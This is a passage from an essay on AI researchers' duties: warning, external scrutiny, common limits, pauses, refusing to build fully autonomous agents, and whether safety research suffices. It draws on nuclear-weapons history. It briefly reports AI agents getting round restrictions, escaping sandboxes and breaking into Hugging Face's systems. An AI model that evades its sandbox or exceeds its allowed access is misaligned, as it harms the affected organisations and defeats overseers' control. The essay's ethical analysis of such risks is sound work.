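The lightest demand is to tell people about the danger. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Einstein had signed days before he died. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The nine other scientists who signed it included Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project more than ten years earlier without telling his colleagues why, and Joliot-Curie, whose team had refused in 1939 to keep its neutron research secret.

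The manifesto led to an organisation, the Pugwash conferences. In 1957 Rotblat helped bring together 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War for the first meeting, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The meetings continued for decades and gave American and Soviet scientists a private way to discuss arms control, which contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground and under water. Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

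Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 spread much faster. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they must build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

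Coxon also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what growing pressure might make companies do. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. His warning is more believable because he gained nothing from Anthropic's valuation and admitted facts that weakened his case.

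The signatories in 1955 had an easier task in one respect, since everyone knew that hydrogen bombs existed and what the Castle Bravo test had done. Coxon was warning about systems nobody has built, so it is more important for AI researchers to publish evidence that others can check, along with their fears.

### Letting outsiders check

In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a committee, with Edward Teller as chairman, to judge the safety of its reactors. In 1950 the committee proposed that nobody should live within a certain distance of a reactor:

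*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *R* is the distance in miles and *P* is the reactor's power in kilowatts of heat. A reactor of 3 million kilowatts, a common size today, would need an empty zone with a radius of about 17 miles. Engineers who could not spare that much land began to put reactors inside strong steel shells instead. The committee belonged to the same commission that owned the reactors, so it was hardly independent, but it still made the designers find something safer.

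Outsiders can check AI companies only if the companies give them access. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the people best placed to see the risks of AI systems in use have financial reasons to play them down, while public researchers lack the data to assess them. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) identified external scrutiny as a key principle for reducing large-scale risks.

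Amodei made a commitment of this kind in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The value of these promises depends on what the evaluators may see, publish and stop. A company head owes them access, and an engineer can at least answer their questions honestly, which is a small burden unless her employer punishes her for it.

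### Pressing for common limits

A researcher can ask for limits on everyone while continuing to work under the existing rules. Linus Pauling, a chemist who had signed the 1955 manifesto, collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists against nuclear testing and gave them to the United Nations in January 1958. They asked for an international agreement, not for American scientists to stop alone.

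In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for common limits on AI development. Two months later, an essay by Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Companies may have to start coordinating before governments are ready. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But rivals that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so even a voluntary agreement may need a government's permission.

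Common limits deal with a problem that Saeri and colleagues describe, in which a developer that slows down alone is worse off while everyone else benefits. A company head who says he has to race because others do should therefore welcome rules that would bind them all, and he has no such excuse if he lobbies against them. One expert on the panel wrote that AI firms that undermine regulation should count as far more responsible than they otherwise would.

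### Pausing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no system of inspection, and France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in 1960. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The following month it set off the largest bomb ever tested. The pause did not prevent a new round of the arms race, but the 1963 treaty followed less than two years after it ended.

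The AI pauses of 2026 were shorter and narrower. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

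OpenAI paused again in late September, after another agent got round its restrictions. This time it stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met.

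These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work at short notice, even in a race. But each followed a security failure and was meant to last until the company had fixed it. Coxon suggested a larger step, a temporary ban on improving what models can do. A developer can repair a sandbox in a few weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent system.

### Refusing to build a whole class of system

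The heaviest demand is not to build a certain kind of system. On 30 October 1949, all eight members present at the meeting of Oppenheimer's committee advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but they differed about how final the refusal should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and should never be produced, and they hoped the United States could set an example by not building it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build one.

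The committee objected that the bomb's power had no limit, so even the knowledge of how to make one was dangerous. The committee did not think the bomb would act by itself. Scientists can therefore have a duty to refuse a class of weapon even when premise 2 is not true of it.

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face took a similar position on AI in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to go on to another step. At the top, it can write and run new code without limits set by people. They argue that the risk to people grows with each level, and they oppose building systems at the top one. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

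In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, so the committee could reject it outright. But programmers already use agents that write and run code, often inside a sandbox. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on how strong the sandbox is, and the July attack showed that the sandbox's owners may be wrong about its strength. A researcher who accepts the position of Mitchell and her colleagues would have to treat an agent as fully autonomous until she had good evidence that its limits would hold.

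### Whether the heavier demands ask too much

Few people would object to a duty to warn or to cooperate with inspectors, but a researcher who pauses or refuses work can lose her job. In the invented example from the discussion of replaceability, one researcher's refusal prevented 41,000 expected deaths even though someone would probably replace her. If resigning cost her \$2 million, she would give up about \$49 per expected death prevented. If the total danger from AI were 0.01 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the cost would be about \$49,000 per expected death, still far less than the usual American figure of \$10 million per life. Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, according to Nautilus.

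The calculation leaves out any good her work would do, and it would change completely if she made the system safer. It also counts only the money she would lose, but an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job has more at stake than a millionaire. Even so, she is more like the factory owner with the chlorine than the firefighter, because she would be giving up work that endangers people, not risking her life to rescue them. A driver can't excuse bad brakes by saying that new ones are expensive. So she may reasonably take some months to find another job, but what she would lose by leaving does not entitle her to continue indefinitely.

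Another objection is that these duties restrict free inquiry. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that conferences ask authors to declare foreseeable military uses of their work and let them attach conditions, such as no use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. It admits that researchers may see such restrictions as a limit on their freedom. But a researcher who declines to build something has not lost any freedom, and warnings and inspections make science more open. Rotblat, quoted by ZNetwork, complained that scientists created nuclear weapons in secret and disregarded the openness of science. Refusal does prevent researchers from gaining knowledge when building a system is the only way to learn how it behaves, which happens more often in AI than in physics.

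The benefits lost depend on how much of the work people give up. Refusing to build more capable models might delay new medicines by years. Refusing only to let agents run without limits would sacrifice much less, because a supervised agent can still search for new drugs, though companies would have to pay the supervisors and wait for their approval.

A broad refusal also carries a greater risk than a narrow one of leaving the field to less careful people. The 1949 committee's answer to this danger was that if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb, the Americans could retaliate with their large stock of atomic bombs. The committee was right to take the possibility seriously. The Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, and Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But retaliation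 would do nothing to stop an AI system that had escaped. Defenders might need capable AI to find the faults in their own software before a hostile system does, though they would not need to let it run without limits.

### Whether safety research is enough

Many AI researchers think they are meeting their duty by working on safety. Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, disagrees in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He thinks that nobody can be certain of controlling a superintelligent system, which would exploit any gap. He therefore argues that imperfect safety work only encourages companies to keep building in the belief that someone will find a solution in time. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, replied that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not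 good enough". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agrees with Hunt that safety can only be a matter of probability, but told him that research might raise the chance of a controllable system from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent.

Whether safety research helps depends on what companies would do without it. Suppose a system built without it would have a probability *p* of disaster, and research lowers this to *p*′. Suppose also that without the research there is a probability *h* that the company would hold back and not build the system at all. Research then reduces the danger only if

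*p*′ < (1 − *h*) × *p*

If research cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, it does good unless the company would otherwise have held back more than half the time, which is hard to believe in a race. On Yampolskiy's figures, cutting the risk from 99 per cent to 98 per cent does harm if the company would otherwise have held back more than about 1 per cent of the time. So Hunt has a strong case if control is nearly hopeless, but a weak one if research can greatly reduce the risk.

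Safety work can also speed up a project directly. In 2017 Leike, Amodei and others published a method for training a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly to give people more control over AI. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract millions of users. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* reports that the techniques which stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also suppress legitimate questions about history or politics. Such misuse is a reason for care in publishing, but it does not make an escape more likely.

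A safety researcher comes closer to meeting her duty if her results can stop a project. Testing whether a model can get out of its sandbox may give the company a reason not to run it, while making the model more pleasant to use mostly gives the company a reason to sell it. If managers ignore bad results, this difference disappears, and she is lending her reputation to work that would have gone ahead anyway. Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and then moved to Anthropic.

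### Warning and going on building

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, but stayed at Anthropic. This is consistent if he thinks his work there lowers the danger. But warning people does not by itself make it permissible to continue. A man who sets fire to his field in a dry summer is just as reckless if he has told the neighbours, unless they can put the fire out or get away.

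A researcher who warns of the danger but continues the work therefore has a duty to explain why her own work makes the danger smaller. As Carlsmith recognised, arguing that her company should exist is not enough. She should also decide in advance what would make her stop, and tell other people. Otherwise she can easily find a reason to stay each time the danger grows, especially if she owns shares in the company. If she runs the company, she should tell the public what would make her halt a project and let outsiders judge whether that has happened.

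Hans Bethe faced this problem over the hydrogen bomb. He refused when Teller asked him to join the project in 1949, and the next year he and 11 other physicists urged the United States to promise never to use the bomb first. But once a workable design appeared in 1951, he went back to Los Alamos to help build it. He later explained that someone else would have done the work otherwise, and that he thought he might still be a force for disarmament there. He said this had seemed quite logical, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.
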